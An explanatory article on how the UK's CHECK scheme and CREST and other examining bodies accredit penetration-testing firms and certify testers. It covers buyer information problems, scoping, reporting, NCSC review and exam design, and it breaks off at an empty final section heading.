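# Accrediting penetration testers: the UK's CHECK scheme and CREST

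## Why buyers wanted penetration testers accredited

In a penetration test, a tester tries to breach a computer system with its owner's permission, using an attacker's tools and techniques, to find out how secure it is. The owner then receives a written report of the findings. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the UK intelligence agency GCHQ that advises the country on computer security, describes the practice in *CHECK penetration testing* as a way of gaining assurance in a system, and compares it to a health check at the doctor's. Banks, government departments, local councils and businesses that take card payments all buy such tests. Most hire an outside firm, because few organisations employ people who could do the work.

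Buyers who lack the skill to run a penetration test usually can't judge the quality of one either. Two British schemes do some of that judging for them: CHECK, which the government runs, and CREST, which the industry founded in 2006.

### What the buyer pays for

Knowles, Baron and McGarr interviewed 54 people in and around the UK trade for their 2015 report, *Analysis and recommendations for standardization in penetration testing and vulnerability assessment*, which divides a typical job into three phases. Before the test, the firm and the client agree the scope, meaning which systems the tester may attack and how far the attack may go. During the test, the tester gathers information about the target, looks for weaknesses and may exploit them to get in. A machine under the tester's control may give access to another network, where the cycle can start again. Afterwards the firm writes up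 its findings, and most firms also hold a meeting to explain them.

The report is often all that the buyer sees of the work. It normally has a section for managers, with a summary and the agreed scope, and a technical section that lists the weaknesses and recommends fixes. PTP (2024), a testing firm that sells through the UK government's online marketplace, offers clients an account of the risk and possible business impact, a list of every vulnerability found, a risk score for each, and advice on repair. Better reports also include a narrative of the attack and logs of the systems the tester touched. The logs give the buyer some idea of what the tester tried, including failed attempts that a list of findings leaves out.

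### Where a scan ends and a test begins

A vulnerability scan is an automated search for known weaknesses, with little or no human follow-up. The Payment Card Industry Security Standards Council (PCI SSC), which sets security rules for businesses that handle card payments, compares scanning in its *ASV Resource Guide* (2024) to turning a doorknob to see whether the door is locked, and penetration testing to trying to pick the lock. A scan needs less skill than a penetration test. In *Test and verify security*, the government of New South Wales advises its agencies to use penetration testers with recognised industry certifications, but accepts that skilled staff without certification can do a vulnerability assessment.

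Human testers are useful partly because they can combine weaknesses. Several firms told Knowles and colleagues that the standard scoring system for vulnerabilities misses chains, in which a few medium-risk flaws together give an attacker a serious way in. Software that rates flaws one at a time would miss them too.

The line between the two services is nonetheless vague. In *The Simulated Security Assessment Ecosystem*, the longer academic version of their study, Knowles, Baron and McGarr ask how much manual review turns a scan into a penetration test, or whether a penetration test must include exploitation. Firms disagreed about this. By default, some exploited weaknesses only to confirm that they were real, and one said that most of its clients disliked exploitation. There are good reasons for restraint, and some testers welcomed it as a sign that the profession was maturing. Others complained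 that short engagements left no time to try out an exploit before using it on a client's system. A careful tester who chose not to exploit a flaw and a lazy one who never got that far can give the buyer much the same report.

### What the buyer cannot see

If a penetration test report lists only three minor flaws, the system may be in good order, or the tester may have lacked skill or spent half the week on another job. Ministry of Testing's *Penetration testing (Pen testing)*, a reference page for software testers, compares a penetration test to a financial audit: the organisation should find its own weaknesses from day to day, and the outsider checks that its process for doing so works. On that view, a well-run organisation should expect a short list, so it can't tell from a short list alone whether the tester was competent.

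Buyers also can't tell how good a test was by waiting to see whether an intruder gets in. An intruder may get in a year later through a flaw that appeared after the test or was outside its agreed scope, and a system may go without a break-in because nobody tried to attack it.

Buyers also have to trust testers with sensitive information and access to their systems. In its *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer's Guide* (2024), NCSC expects clients to hand over security documentation, such as a map of the network, along with any current vulnerability assessment, and to set up any test accounts the testers need. It also expects clients to verify afterwards that the testers have removed anything they added to the system. The finished report is sensitive too, because it describes ways to break into the system.

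Testers can also break things. *Penetration Testing of Industrial Control Systems* (Duggan, 2005), a paper from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, describes how a gas utility hired a security consultancy to test its office network. The consultants strayed into a part of the network that connected directly to the system controlling the pipelines. Their test locked up that system, and the utility could not send gas to its customers for four hours. Even a ping sweep, which only sends a short message to each address to see which machines answer, has caused accidents on industrial networks. One set a nine-foot robotic arm swinging, and another stalled a chip-making plant and ruined $50,000 worth of silicon wafers. These are anecdotes, and Duggan does not say how often such accidents happen, but they explain why a buyer might care about a tester's caution as well as skill.

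Firms told Knowles and colleagues that competitors were selling vulnerability assessments as penetration tests, which the study calls "up-branding" and reports as widespread. Firms have an interest in saying this about their rivals, but some clients also complained of poor reports. One described the reports it received as often little more than the output of Nessus, a common scanning program, saved as a PDF. Another said that "you need to be an expert yourself to buy an expert". Buyers tended to choose on price and often could not tell firms apart, even some that already held CHECK or CREST approval.

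Those interviews took place when CHECK had run for over a decade and CREST for most of one, so they are evidence of a complaint that survived both schemes, but only indirect evidence of what buyers worried about beforehand. The confusion was not new. PCI SSC's *Information Supplement* (2008) already explained to card businesses that a vulnerability assessment identifies and reports weaknesses, whereas a penetration test attempts to exploit them. Under the council's rules at the time of the interviews, a firm that sold the mandatory quarterly scans had to pass a trial on the council's own systems and recertify every year, while a firm that sold the mandatory penetration tests had to meet no set standard of competence. An automated search for known flaws is much easier to examine than a penetration test.

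### A market for lemons

The economist George Akerlof (1970) analysed what happens when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. His article, *The Market for "Lemons"*, uses the example of second-hand cars, where a "lemon" is a bad one. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), explaining that year's economics prize, called the article probably the most important single contribution to the economics of information.

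Invented prices show how the argument applies to testing. Suppose a careful penetration test costs a firm £8,000 to carry out and is worth £10,000 to the client, while a scan sold as a test costs £1,000 and is worth £2,000. Half the firms sell careful tests and half sell scans. A client who cannot tell them apart will pay no more than the average value, £6,000. At that price the careful firm loses £2,000 on every job, so it leaves the market or starts selling scans. Clients come to expect scans, and the price falls to £2,000 or less. Clients who wanted a real test go without one, although a price of £9,000 would have suited both sides.

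If a share *s* of the firms is careful, clients will pay up to 10,000*s* + 2,000(1 − *s*) pounds. Careful firms can stay in business only if that sum reaches £8,000, which requires *s* to be at least three-quarters. The market can therefore include some careless firms, but if they make up more than a quarter of it, the careful ones go out of business.

The outcome is worse in Akerlof's own model, where trade stops altogether because quality varies by degrees. In dollar terms, cars are worth anything from nothing to $2,000 to their owners and 50% more to buyers, so every car should change hands. But at a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than $1,000 will sell. The average car on offer is then worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so no buyer will pay $1,000. The same thing happens at any other price.

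The market for penetration tests did not collapse in this way, and firms kept selling tests, including good ones. The model also fits imperfectly, because a used car is good or bad before anyone sells it, whereas a testing firm decides how hard to work on each job. An examination can establish what a tester is able to do, but not what the tester did for a particular client. This limit matters because Knowles and colleagues attributed poor reports to firms' business decisions, not to testers' incompetence.

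Another objection is that some buyers do not want quality. Several testing firms said that their clients wanted a test only to satisfy a requirement, and resented the discovery of any problems. Such a client is happy to be sold a scan as a test, because it gets a cheap pass. This harms those who rely on the result, such as a regulator, a card company or the other organisations on a shared network. Accreditation then has to protect these third parties, and the buyer may even prefer a lax accreditor.

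### Certification, accreditation and licensing

Markets develop defences against hidden quality, and Akerlof listed several. Guarantees shift the risk to the seller. Brand names let a disappointed customer retaliate by shopping elsewhere. Neither suits penetration testing well, because no firm can honestly promise that it has found every flaw, and a customer who never learns that the test was poor has nothing to retaliate for. That leaves the judgement of an outsider, which can take several forms:

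- **Certification** is a formal finding that a person has shown a defined competence, typically by passing an examination.
- **Accreditation** is a formal finding that a firm meets a scheme's standard.
- **Licensing** is a legal rule that nobody may sell a service without official permission.

Unlike the other two, licensing bars those who fail from working, so a doctor may not practise without a licence. A testing firm without accreditation may still sell its services, and each client decides how much the lack of accreditation matters.

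The testing trade speaks of accrediting firms, and "accreditation" has that sense here. ISO/IEC 17000:2020, the international standard vocabulary for this field, reserves the word for the approval of bodies that do the assessing. Gaia-X's *Accreditation* reproduces the standard's definition, which is an independent finding that such a body is competent, impartial and consistent. Gaia-X's *Certification* defines certification as an independent finding about anything else. Under these definitions, an organisation accredits an examining body, and the examining body certifies people, products or companies.

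In the invented market above, a trustworthy badge would let careful firms charge up to £10,000 again. Each careful test produces £2,000 of value beyond its cost, so the badge is worth having only if it costs the firm less than that per test. It must also be hard to get for firms that sell disguised scans. Such a firm makes at most £1,000 a job once clients have caught on, but could make up to £9,000 with a badge that clients trust, so the more they trust the badge, the harder these firms will try to get it.

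Even a sound scheme gives buyers limited assurance. Gaia-X's *Attestation* states that, under the ISO vocabulary, a formal statement that someone has met a standard gives no legal guarantee by itself. NCSC likewise warns buyers that a company's membership of CHECK does not guarantee that using it will be free of security risk.

### The two British schemes

CHECK is the government's scheme for approving companies to test public-sector systems. NCSC runs it, having taken over from CESG, GCHQ's earlier information-security arm. Within approved companies, NCSC also approves individual testers in two grades, CHECK Team Leader and CHECK Team Member. The scheme is intended for central government departments, other public bodies, and the organisations that make up the UK's critical national infrastructure. NCSC refers everyone else to its general guidance on buying a test. CHECK has been compulsory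 for some customers. According to Knowles and colleagues, writing in 2016, councils and other public bodies had to have an IT Health Check, the public sector's name for a penetration test, to join the Public Services Network, which connected them to one another.

CREST is a not-for-profit membership body, founded as the Council of Registered Ethical Security Testers. It accredits firms and examines individual testers, and it now also covers related services such as incident response, which deals with break-ins after they happen. It has over 500 member companies worldwide. Any buyer may hire a CREST member. No general rule requires private companies to do so, though some regulators and large customers ask for it. CREST's members are the firms it judges, and a few of the people Knowles and colleagues interviewed criticised industry-run standards for lacking independence. Akerlof described a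 related danger in 1970, that private institutions that vouch for quality can become concentrations of power, with ill effects of their own.

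## How a CHECK test is scoped, run, reported and reviewed

CESG started CHECK to improve a service that private companies were already selling to government departments. Sources give the launch year as 1999 or 2001, and 1999 is more likely. The best evidence is Intertek's sales page, *PSN Code of Connection IT Health Check (ITHC)*, which counts the company's testing arm among four founding members in 1999, though a company's claim about itself is weak evidence. Another supplier advertises on the Digital Marketplace, the government's online catalogue of services, that it has held CHECK approval continuously since 2001, which is consistent with a 1999 launch. *CESG CHECK explained*, an article on a jobs site, gives the 2001 date, but it is a poor guide to the history. It also says that CHECK replaced a scheme called IASME, whose operator Knowles and colleagues list among the bodies active in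 2015.

### The early scheme

NCSC's *Service Provision Guidelines* contain the older rules. The guidelines are undated, but CESG probably wrote much of the text, because the technical subjects they list include Windows NT, Microsoft's operating system for businesses in the 1990s.

Under these rules a firm nominated its testers, and the agency had to approve each one. Every tester needed at least SC, a level of government security clearance. CHECK Team Members qualified on their experience and academic record. The grade was meant as training, and they could work on a test only under a CHECK Team Leader. Team Leaders had to pass a practical exam called the Assault Course, which covered UNIX, Windows NT, network protocols, firewalls and the use of network testing tools. The handbook *Unauthorised Access*, excerpted in O'Reilly's *Communication–Electronics Security Group CHECK*, says Team Leaders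 had to retake the course every three years but should not expect it to change much.

A firm with at least one Team Leader had "Green Light" status and could carry out CHECK tests. If its last Team Leader left, it dropped to "Red Light" and could no longer do so, which meant that one resignation could shut a small firm out of government work. The rule remains in place although the Assault Course has ended. The Cyber Scheme, one of the bodies that examine testers, repeats it in a 2025 leaflet, *The CHECK Scheme*.

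In January 2006, a would-be applicant wrote in a post to a penetration testers' mailing list, *Becoming a CHECK subscriber* (system account, 2006), that only 28 firms had full CHECK approval and that the scheme was temporarily closed to newcomers. The poster gave the fees as £7,200 for the company and £1,600 per person for each Assault Course, so a firm that put two people through one course each would have paid £10,400. The poster did not know whether both fees were annual, and nobody answered in the archived thread. These figures come from one anonymous person who had not yet joined, so they are only a rough guide to what the scheme cost.

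CESG ran the Assault Course itself but, according to Knowles and colleagues, could not meet demand. It dropped the course and accepted exams from industry bodies instead.

### What a firm needs to join

NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) sets out the newer rules. NCSC issued the first version in March 2024 and version 1.1 that November, and planned to review it every autumn. Firms must also follow separate working practices and a contract called the Ecosystem Agreement.

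A firm needs a Cyber Essentials Plus certificate, which shows that an outside assessor has tested its basic security controls. The certificate must cover all the firm's systems that hold information about its customers' tests. The firm also names a Service Owner, who answers to NCSC for the whole service, and a Technical Lead, who answers for the quality of the testing and the reports. NCSC normally expects the Technical Lead to be an experienced penetration tester, but does not require it.

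Team Leaders and Team Members both need SC clearance and a professional title from the UK Cyber Security Council, the profession's self-regulatory body. Team Leaders need the Principal title and Team Members need the Practitioner title. Team Leaders must also be permanent employees, have a record of satisfactory work with customers, and attend at least two NCSC masterclasses or events a year. Team Members can be subcontractors. Nobody in either grade may do CHECK work for two firms, so two companies cannot qualify by sharing one Team Leader. NCSC also expects member firms to carry out CHECK tests regularly, which should discourage firms from joining only to use the logo.

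When Knowles and colleagues described the scheme in the mid-2010s, applicants submitted their own testing methodologies and examples of earlier reports. Every member must now follow a methodology that NCSC wrote.

NCSC also checks whether the firm or its officers have convictions, such as fraud or tax evasion, that could bar them from government contracts, and it looks up the firm's commercial credit rating. A poor rating does not necessarily keep a firm out. NCSC makes these checks when a firm joins and perhaps at intervals afterwards, and it tells buyers to do their own financial checks.

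NCSC has also not assessed any CHECK member's ability to analyse specialist technology, including operational technology (the systems that run physical equipment such as pumps and valves). It tells buyers in critical infrastructure to verify suppliers' claims themselves and to consider bringing in the manufacturer. A customer like the gas utility in Duggan's account, whose testers shut down its pipeline controls, would have to make those extra checks.

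### Agreeing the scope

NCSC requires the firm and the customer to hold a scoping meeting. The people at the customer who would bear the consequences of a break-in explain what worries them most, and its technical staff show where the organisation's systems begin and end. A CHECK Team Leader from the firm works out what testing would give a full picture of the system's weaknesses. This is usually the Primary CHECK Team Leader, who is named as accountable for the test. A colleague who attends instead must pass on everything relevant. The two sides must settle which system the firm will test, which threats matter, which technologies the system uses and what types of test to run. The firm also describes its tools so the customer can be satisfied that they are safe and come from trusted sources.

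The customer and the testing firm must agree "a realistic amount of time" for a thorough test. NCSC gives no formula for this, and the customer pays for the time. One supplier on the Digital Marketplace lists a CHECK health check at £1,100 a day, so five more days would cost £5,500. A customer choosing on price will want fewer days, and a firm that insists on more may lose the contract.

Sometimes the customer wants testers to leave a critical machine alone because a fault there would do too much harm. NCSC then expects the firm to assess the machine another way, for example by comparing the version and patch numbers of its software with lists of known vulnerabilities. This is safer but gives weaker evidence, because a version number shows that a flaw may be present but not whether an attacker could reach it. Testing the other machines carries some risk too. The firm has to tell the customer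 this and make sure the customer has a plan to keep its business running if something breaks.

A customer may also ask for a test that won't help, such as NCSC's example of a test at the wrong stage of a project. If the firm knows that a test is unsuitable, it must explain why and suggest an alternative. If the customer insists, the firm can go ahead, but it must record its advice and the customer's decision in the report. This rule is useful when a customer wants only a cheap pass, because a regulator or partner organisation that later reads the report will see that the firm objected. Its weakness is that the firm decides whether a request is unsuitable, and loses the job if the customer walks away.

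For public bodies that connect to the Public Services Network, the test also has a minimum scope. The government's *IT Health Check (ITHC)* (2022) guidance covers external systems, such as email and web servers, firewalls, remote access for staff and any connections that suppliers use. Inside the network, it covers the set-up of desktops, servers, laptops and wireless networks, and whether the organisation keeps its software up to date. It calls for both scanning and manual analysis. An organisation with many devices may have the firm scan a sample of at least 10% of them.

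A 10% sample will usually catch common faults but often miss rare ones. Suppose a council has 3,000 devices and the firm scans 300 at random. If the council's standard laptop set-up has left the same flaw on 600 machines, the scan will almost certainly find it. If the flaw is on 20 machines, the scan will miss it about one time in eight. If it is on one forgotten server, the scan will miss it nine times in ten, and an attacker needs only one flawed machine. NCSC's own Standard sets no percentage. It requires a sample that suits the system and takes account of how critical each component is, and the firm must explain in its report any sampling that reduced the scope. A firm that follows both sets of rules would therefore deliberately include the important servers and choose the laptops at random.

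### Running the test

The firm then writes a test strategy around the kinds of attacker the customer fears. The testers imitate an outsider by trying to connect to a machine and obtain login details for it. They imitate an insider, such as a dishonest employee, by starting with an ordinary account and trying to gain extra privileges, get round access controls and avoid monitoring. They imitate an attacker who already controls one machine by trying to reach other machines and networks. NCSC treats these tests as a typical minimum, which the firm adapts to the scope.

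Within that strategy, the firm has to test each threat against each major component of the system, and try each mode of attack and each variation of it. Guessing passwords, for example, is a mode of attack, and the list of passwords the testers try is a variation. Nobody can try every possible password, so NCSC accepts a representative selection of weak ones. Where time is short, the firm prioritises the areas of greatest risk.

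For a test of a network and its servers, NCSC sets these minimum steps:

1. Map the network to list the devices on it.
2. Scan each device's ports, the numbered channels through which programs accept connections, to see which are open.
3. Identify the services running behind the open ports.
4. Identify and rank the vulnerabilities.
5. Exploit vulnerabilities.
6. Do what a real attacker would do next, such as keeping access, gaining privileges, moving to other machines and copying out sensitive data.

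NCSC based its definitions of these steps on the output of a language model, Perplexity's pplx-7b-online, and acknowledges this in a footnote.

Tests of web applications follow a similar sequence. The testers list every address at which the application accepts requests, and check for the ten most serious web security risks listed by OWASP, a foundation that publishes security advice. They must repeat tests with different user roles, because an ordinary user may be able to reach a page meant only for administrators. They must also try two common attacks, planting malicious code in a page that other users will open and tricking a logged-in user's browser into sending a request.

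These minimums mean that a CHECK test must include exploitation, whereas the firms interviewed by Knowles and colleagues disagreed about whether a penetration test has to. Testers do not have to exploit every flaw they find, and NCSC forbids deliberate damage and requires all reasonable efforts to avoid accidents. The firm and the customer stay in contact throughout so that both know which tests are under way. Before using a tool they did not mention at the scoping meeting, testers must discuss it with the customer.

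Firms may use automated scanners to cover more ground, but "heavy reliance on such tools without providing sufficient interpretation" does not meet the Standard. NCSC says this is because customers depend on the firm to interpret the results. Pen Test Partners' *What testers need to know about the changes to the CHECK scheme*, a blog post by a CHECK provider, argues that CHECK was always about more than running a scan and that NCSC has become clearer about what that means in practice. NCSC does not define "heavy" or "sufficient", so a reviewer has to judge from the finished report and might find it hard to tell if a firm had only run a scanner and rewritten the output well.

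After testing, the firm removes, as far as possible, whatever it added to the customer's system. Once the customer confirms that it has the report, the firm either erases its test data or moves it to a secure store for as long as the law requires. Testers must not take sensitive data off the customer's network, except what will go into the report.

### The report and its severity ratings

The Primary CHECK Team Leader, or another Team Leader who worked on the test, writes the report, and the Primary CHECK Team Leader signs it off. The report names both. NCSC requires a non-technical summary that explains how the testing met the agreed scope, describes the overall state of the system and states the most serious effect the testers achieved. The report must also give the dates of the test, the machines in and out of scope, and any restrictions the customer imposed, so a reader can tell whether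 a short list of findings came from a full test or a limited one.

The firm must confirm, whenever possible, that each vulnerability exists. It then lists the machines affected, describes the likely impact on the customer and recommends a fix. Recommendations must not favour any vendor's products, and if the customer can't apply the full fix within a reasonable time, the firm must offer an alternative. Better reports also include a narrative of the attack and logs, but no rule requires them.

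Every vulnerability gets a rating of HIGH, MEDIUM, LOW or INFORMATIONAL. The firm may add a score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard scale from 0 to 10, but the score cannot replace the rating. Testers base the rating on the CVSS score, the impact on the customer and any protections already in place.

An invented example shows how a high score can be lowered. A council keeps copies of old public planning maps on an internal server. The server's file-sharing program has a published flaw that lets anyone who can connect to it run commands. The flaw has a CVSS base score of 9.8 because an attacker needs no password or help from a user and gains complete control. The base score describes the flaw itself, so it is the same for every organisation that runs the program.

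The testers then look at the council's own server. A firewall lets only two administrators' computers connect to the server. The testers try to connect from an ordinary office computer and fail. They then connect from an administrator's computer, with the council's agreement, and exploit the flaw. They find no personal data on the server and no route from it to any other machine. They rate the vulnerability MEDIUM.

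The testers must explain why they lowered the severity. They might write that the flaw scores 9.8 but that only two computers can reach the server, that an attempt from elsewhere failed, and that the data is public and the council has other copies. They would recommend installing the update or, if the council can't do that soon, switching off the program. With this explanation, the council's staff will know that MEDIUM no longer applies if someone later opens the firewall to the whole office. If the testers had found a password on the server that also opened the payroll system, they would have had good reason to leave the rating at HIGH.

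NCSC requires a firm to explain lowering a severity rating, but not raising one. That makes sense, because a customer that wants a clean report will press for lower ratings. The government's *IT Health Check (ITHC)* guidance for the Public Services Network asks for CVSS base scores where possible, so the council's report for that purpose would normally show the 9.8 beside the MEDIUM.

### How NCSC reviews the work

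NCSC assesses firms when they join and samples their work at random throughout the year. To allow this, firms must upload their reports on systems classified below SECRET to a secure NCSC portal, and must write that duty into their contracts with customers. For systems at SECRET and above, the customer keeps the report and shows it to NCSC on request. NCSC sends technical feedback to the firm's Technical Lead, who must act on it. NCSC may also ask customers for their opinion.

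NCSC's data scientists also search the reports for vulnerabilities that turn up across government and critical infrastructure, so that it can issue advice or commission work on widespread problems. NCSC anonymises the results and promises not to "name and shame" any organisation. Even so, firms have told it that some customers don't understand why it collects reports and are uncomfortable about handing them over. Their discomfort is reasonable, because a central store of such reports would be valuable to an attacker. But without the store, NCSC would have to ask each firm for examples of its work, and the firm could send only its best.

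Reviewing a sample of reports can miss the poor ones. If a firm delivers 40 reports in a year, four of them poor, and a reviewer reads five at random, the chance of picking at least one of the four is only about 43%, even if the reviewer recognises a poor report every time. NCSC's buyer's guide does not state how many reports NCSC reads. The reviewer also sees only the report and, like the customer, cannot tell from it whether the testers missed a flaw.

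The older Guidelines gave NCSC more chances to see the testing itself:

| | Service Provision Guidelines | Standard and buyer's guide (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of a test | The firm tries to notify NCSC at least five working days beforehand | No such rule |
| Before testing | The firm sends the customer a preliminary report on the scope | The two sides hold a scoping meeting |
| Reports | The firm sends NCSC a copy of each within a month | The firm uploads reports on systems below SECRET |
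| Observation | NCSC attends selected tests | No mention |
| Audit | NCSC audits periodically, with access to premises and systems | NCSC samples work at random, and the firm files a yearly management report |
| Team Leader | On site throughout | Available to the testers and the customer throughout |
| Automated tools | The firm must use them where relevant | The firm may use them |
| Disrupting a service | Part of the suggested strategy | Not in the strategy |

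The working practices and the Ecosystem Agreement may contain some of the missing duties. NCSC had reserved the right to end a firm's membership if the firm failed to send in reports or refused observation, and it normally watched newly approved firms more closely than established ones.

NCSC needed advance notice of tests to choose which ones to attend. An observer can see things that never reach the report, such as testers leaving a scanner to run unattended. The Guidelines do not record how often anyone attended. A visit takes an expert a whole day, in which a reviewer could read several reports. Testing also no longer always happens at the customer's premises. QinetiQ (2024), a defence technology company that sells CHECK tests, offers both on-site and remote ones. That may explain why the Team Leader no longer has to be on site, but it doesn't explain the loss of observation, since an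 observer could follow a remote test over a shared screen.

### Who has to use CHECK

The government's *IT Health Check (ITHC)* guidance tells central government bodies to use a testing firm that belongs to CHECK. Other public bodies, such as councils, may instead use a firm approved by CREST or by either of two smaller certification schemes, Tiger Scheme and the Cyber Scheme. A council must have a health check to join the Public Services Network, but it does not have to use a CHECK firm.

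Firms that sell CHECK tests describe a wider duty to use them. *A buyer's guide to CHECK in 2025*, written for Pen Test Partners (Cradduck, 2025), states that organisations must use CHECK for any system that handles information marked OFFICIAL or above. OFFICIAL is the lowest classification and covers most of what government does, so under this rule nearly every public body would have to buy a CHECK test. Intertek sets the threshold higher, at OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE. Because the two firms disagree and both profit if customers believe that CHECK is mandatory, the government's guidance is the better authority, although it dates from February 2022 and concerns only one network.

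Even the duty on central government has been weak. The handbook excerpted by O'Reilly, written while CESG ran the scheme, says that departments were supposed to hire CHECK firms but that CESG had no power to make them, so "they use who they like". Jisc's *Penetration testing*, a guide from the body that provides digital services to UK universities, says that an organisation needed a penetration test to connect to an earlier government network, the Government Secure Intranet, and that using a CHECK firm was strongly recommended but not required. The departments that use other firms may be the ones that most want an easy test, and NCSC never sees their reports.

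The handbook also says that the fee rose "out of all reason every year" and that paying it was the hardest part of getting CHECK status. This is one practitioner's view, given without figures. If it was right, the fee did little to protect buyers. In the previous section's invented market, a firm selling disguised scans could make up to £8,000 more on each job if it had a badge that clients trusted. One such job could have covered the £7,200 company fee that the mailing-list poster quoted in 2006. A fee that size would mainly burden small, careful firms with few government customers. CHECK had to rely on the exam and the review of firms' reports to keep careless firms out.

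## How individual testers are examined

CESG accepted exams from CREST, Tigerscheme and the Cyber Scheme in place of its own Assault Course. At that time, testers qualified for CHECK by passing an exam at the right level, holding security clearance and, according to Knowles and colleagues, meeting some further criteria that CESG did not publish. The professional titles that NCSC now requires depend partly on an exam and partly on the tester's record at work.

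### The ladder of exams

CREST examines penetration testers at three main grades: Practitioner (CPSA), Registered (CRT) and Certified (CCT). Certified candidates specialise in either infrastructure, meaning networks and the computers on them, or web applications. In 2016 Knowles and colleagues listed the hours of experience for each grade and the matching exams from the other two bodies. CREST now gives the experience in years.

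| Level | CREST | Experience, 2016 | Experience, now | Cyber Scheme | Tigerscheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Practitioner | 2,500 hours | 2 years | CSA | AST |
| Intermediate | Registered | 6,000 hours | 3 years or more | CSTM | QSTM |
| Advanced | Certified | 10,000 hours | 5 to 6 years or more | CSTL | SST |

At about 1,750 working hours a year, the 2016 figures come to roughly 1.4, 3.4 and 5.7 years. CREST's expectations have therefore changed little, though it now expects somewhat more of beginners. The figures indicate the level of each exam and are not entry requirements. Candidates for the Registered exam must already hold the Practitioner certificate, but CREST sets no prerequisites for the Certified exam. Someone who passed the Certified exam after a year in the job would hold the same certificate as a tester with ten years' experience.

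Tigerscheme started in 2007, a year after CREST. In *Certifications*, a post to a penetration testers' mailing list, Blyth (2007) listed its strengths as independence, a university-based exam and having customers on its management committee. These would have appealed to buyers who disliked an examiner run by the testing firms, but the scheme declined. By June 2023, the NI Cyber Security Centre accepted assessors' Tigerscheme certificates only until they expired (*Course Details and Certification Body Requirements*, 2023), and CREST now describes Tigerscheme as a former provider of CHECK exams.

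The Cyber Scheme is a not-for-profit company in Cheltenham. Professional Security's *Olympia expo review* dates it to 2013, when it began examining testers under a government contract. The Cyber Scheme's *Becoming a CHECK Provider* says NCSC treats the company's Team Member exam (CSTM) as equal to CREST's Registered exam, and its Team Leader exam (CSTL) as equal to CREST's Certified exam. Candidates therefore have a reason to pick whichever exam they think is easier, and both bodies earn fees from candidates, so NCSC has to make sure the two don't compete by lowering the standard.

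Some employers care more about an American certificate, the Offensive Security Certified Professional (OSCP). People in the UK trade told Knowles and colleagues that it was becoming more popular because of its demanding practical exam. CREST later agreed to give its Registered certificate to OSCP holders who paid a fee and passed a written exam, but a certificate obtained that way did not count towards CHECK.

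### What candidates have to do

The Practitioner exam is entirely multiple choice. Under CREST's *Notes for Candidates* (2021), candidates have two hours to answer 120 questions without books or notes. This is an inexpensive way to test a wide range of knowledge, but a candidate can pass without having to attack a system.

The Registered exam is practical. At a commercial test centre, the candidate uses a virtual machine (a simulated computer) running Kali Linux, an operating system supplied with common attack tools. The virtual machine connects to a small network in which CREST has planted flaws. In one of CREST's sample questions, worth five marks, the candidate must break into the machine at a given address and copy out a "trophy", a short piece of text hidden in a file there. Other tasks involve escaping from a locked-down desktop or accessing a machine that the network's routing puts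 out of reach. The exam lasts 150 minutes and carries 160 marks, and software grades the answers.

The Certified exam has three parts. Candidates first answer 60 multiple-choice questions in an hour. They then have two hours for a written scenario based on material such as a scanning tool's output. CREST's *Top Tips* (2024) for the written exam lists the possible tasks: scoping a test, writing up a finding, summarising the results for technical staff or managers, and reviewing someone else's scoping document or report for quality. CREST's assessors mark the scenario by hand. The practical part lasts three hours. On a Windows network, for instance, a candidate must gain a foothold on one machine, work out which accounts exist, move to other machines and obtain greater privileges.

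An assessor is in the room during The Cyber Scheme's exam. The Cyber Scheme's *CSTM (Cyber Scheme Team Member)* describes a practical of two and a half hours, including a short report, followed by an oral exam on the candidate's work and a 15-minute technical interview. The assessor asks why the candidate ran a command, what the risks were and what result to expect. Candidates who can explain a command get more marks than those who copied it from a cheat sheet without knowing why it worked. An earlier version, described in The Cyber Scheme's *Joining Instructions*, also had an hour of long written answers and an hour of multiple choice.

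In The Cyber Scheme's *Cyber Scheme Team Leader (CSTL) Infrastructure Exam*, the assessor also plays the client. Each candidate has up to ten minutes to ask questions about the scope, then four and a half hours to attack the network. Afterwards the candidate draws a map of the network on a whiteboard and explains the main findings to the client. The exam costs £1,600 plus VAT, and the Team Member exam costs £600 plus VAT.

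Until 2024, CREST held its Certified practical in hotels, where an assessor was present and candidates used their own laptops and tools. The scenario and the practical together took six hours. CREST now offers the exam at over 1,000 test centres worldwide and usually returns the practical results within a day. The exam is easier to get to, and software marks every candidate the same way, but the invigilator has no technical role, so nobody who understands the work watches candidates do it. The Cyber Scheme's assessor can see poor technique behind a right answer, but takes at most six candidates at a time, and two assessors may judge the same candidate differently.

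### What a pass shows

Passing a timed practical is good evidence that a person can find and exploit known flaws with standard tools, without help. That is enough to distinguish a penetration tester from someone who can only run a scanner, because even in the part of the Registered exam about flaws that scanners typically find, candidates have to exploit the flaws to get the answer.

Candidates can pass CREST's exams without scoring in every area. The infrastructure half of the Registered exam has five sections of 20 marks, and the pass mark is 60 out of 100. A candidate with full marks in three sections would pass that half with nothing in the other two, even if one of them was vulnerability assessment. In the Certified practical, four modules carry 30 marks each and one carries 60, with a pass mark of two-thirds. A candidate with full marks in the four smaller modules could leave the largest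 blank and still pass. Few candidates will score so unevenly, but CREST's *Top Tips* (2023) tells them that speed in one area can make up for unfamiliarity with another. The Cyber Scheme is stricter about breadth. Its Team Member candidates must reach 60% separately in six of seven practical topics.

Candidates in a practical also know from the question that the flaw exists. A tester on a real job may face a well-run system with little wrong, and has to decide when to stop looking. Exam technique can be bad practice outside the exam. CREST advises candidates to go only as far as they need to get the answer, and not to examine several services when the task concerns one, but a CHECK tester has to look for every obvious vulnerability within the scope.

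Exam tasks are also smaller than those in a real test. CREST gives one mark for each minute of expected work and, according to its *Top Tips* (2024) for the practical exam, reduces the number and complexity of the flaws to fit the time available. Guessing a password in the exam should take a few minutes at most. CREST describes the exam as an "artificial environment", and a candidate who crashes a practice machine doesn't disrupt a real service such as a gas supply. The Cyber Scheme deals with this partly through an interview, which includes a question about the risks of scanning an industrial control device.

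Scoping and report writing are hard to test in a hands-on exam. CREST's Certified exam tests them on paper using a written description of the client, so candidates don't face a client who changes their mind or presses for fewer days. The Cyber Scheme's assessor can do both while playing the client, but only for ten minutes. CREST's Registered exam tests neither skill, whereas the Cyber Scheme's equivalent requires candidates to write a summary for executives. This difference matters little under CHECK, where a Team Leader must write the report, but it matters more to a private client whose tester holds only the Registered certificate. The Cyber Scheme accepts that a pass "merely demonstrates technical competence".

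### Why the exams go out of date

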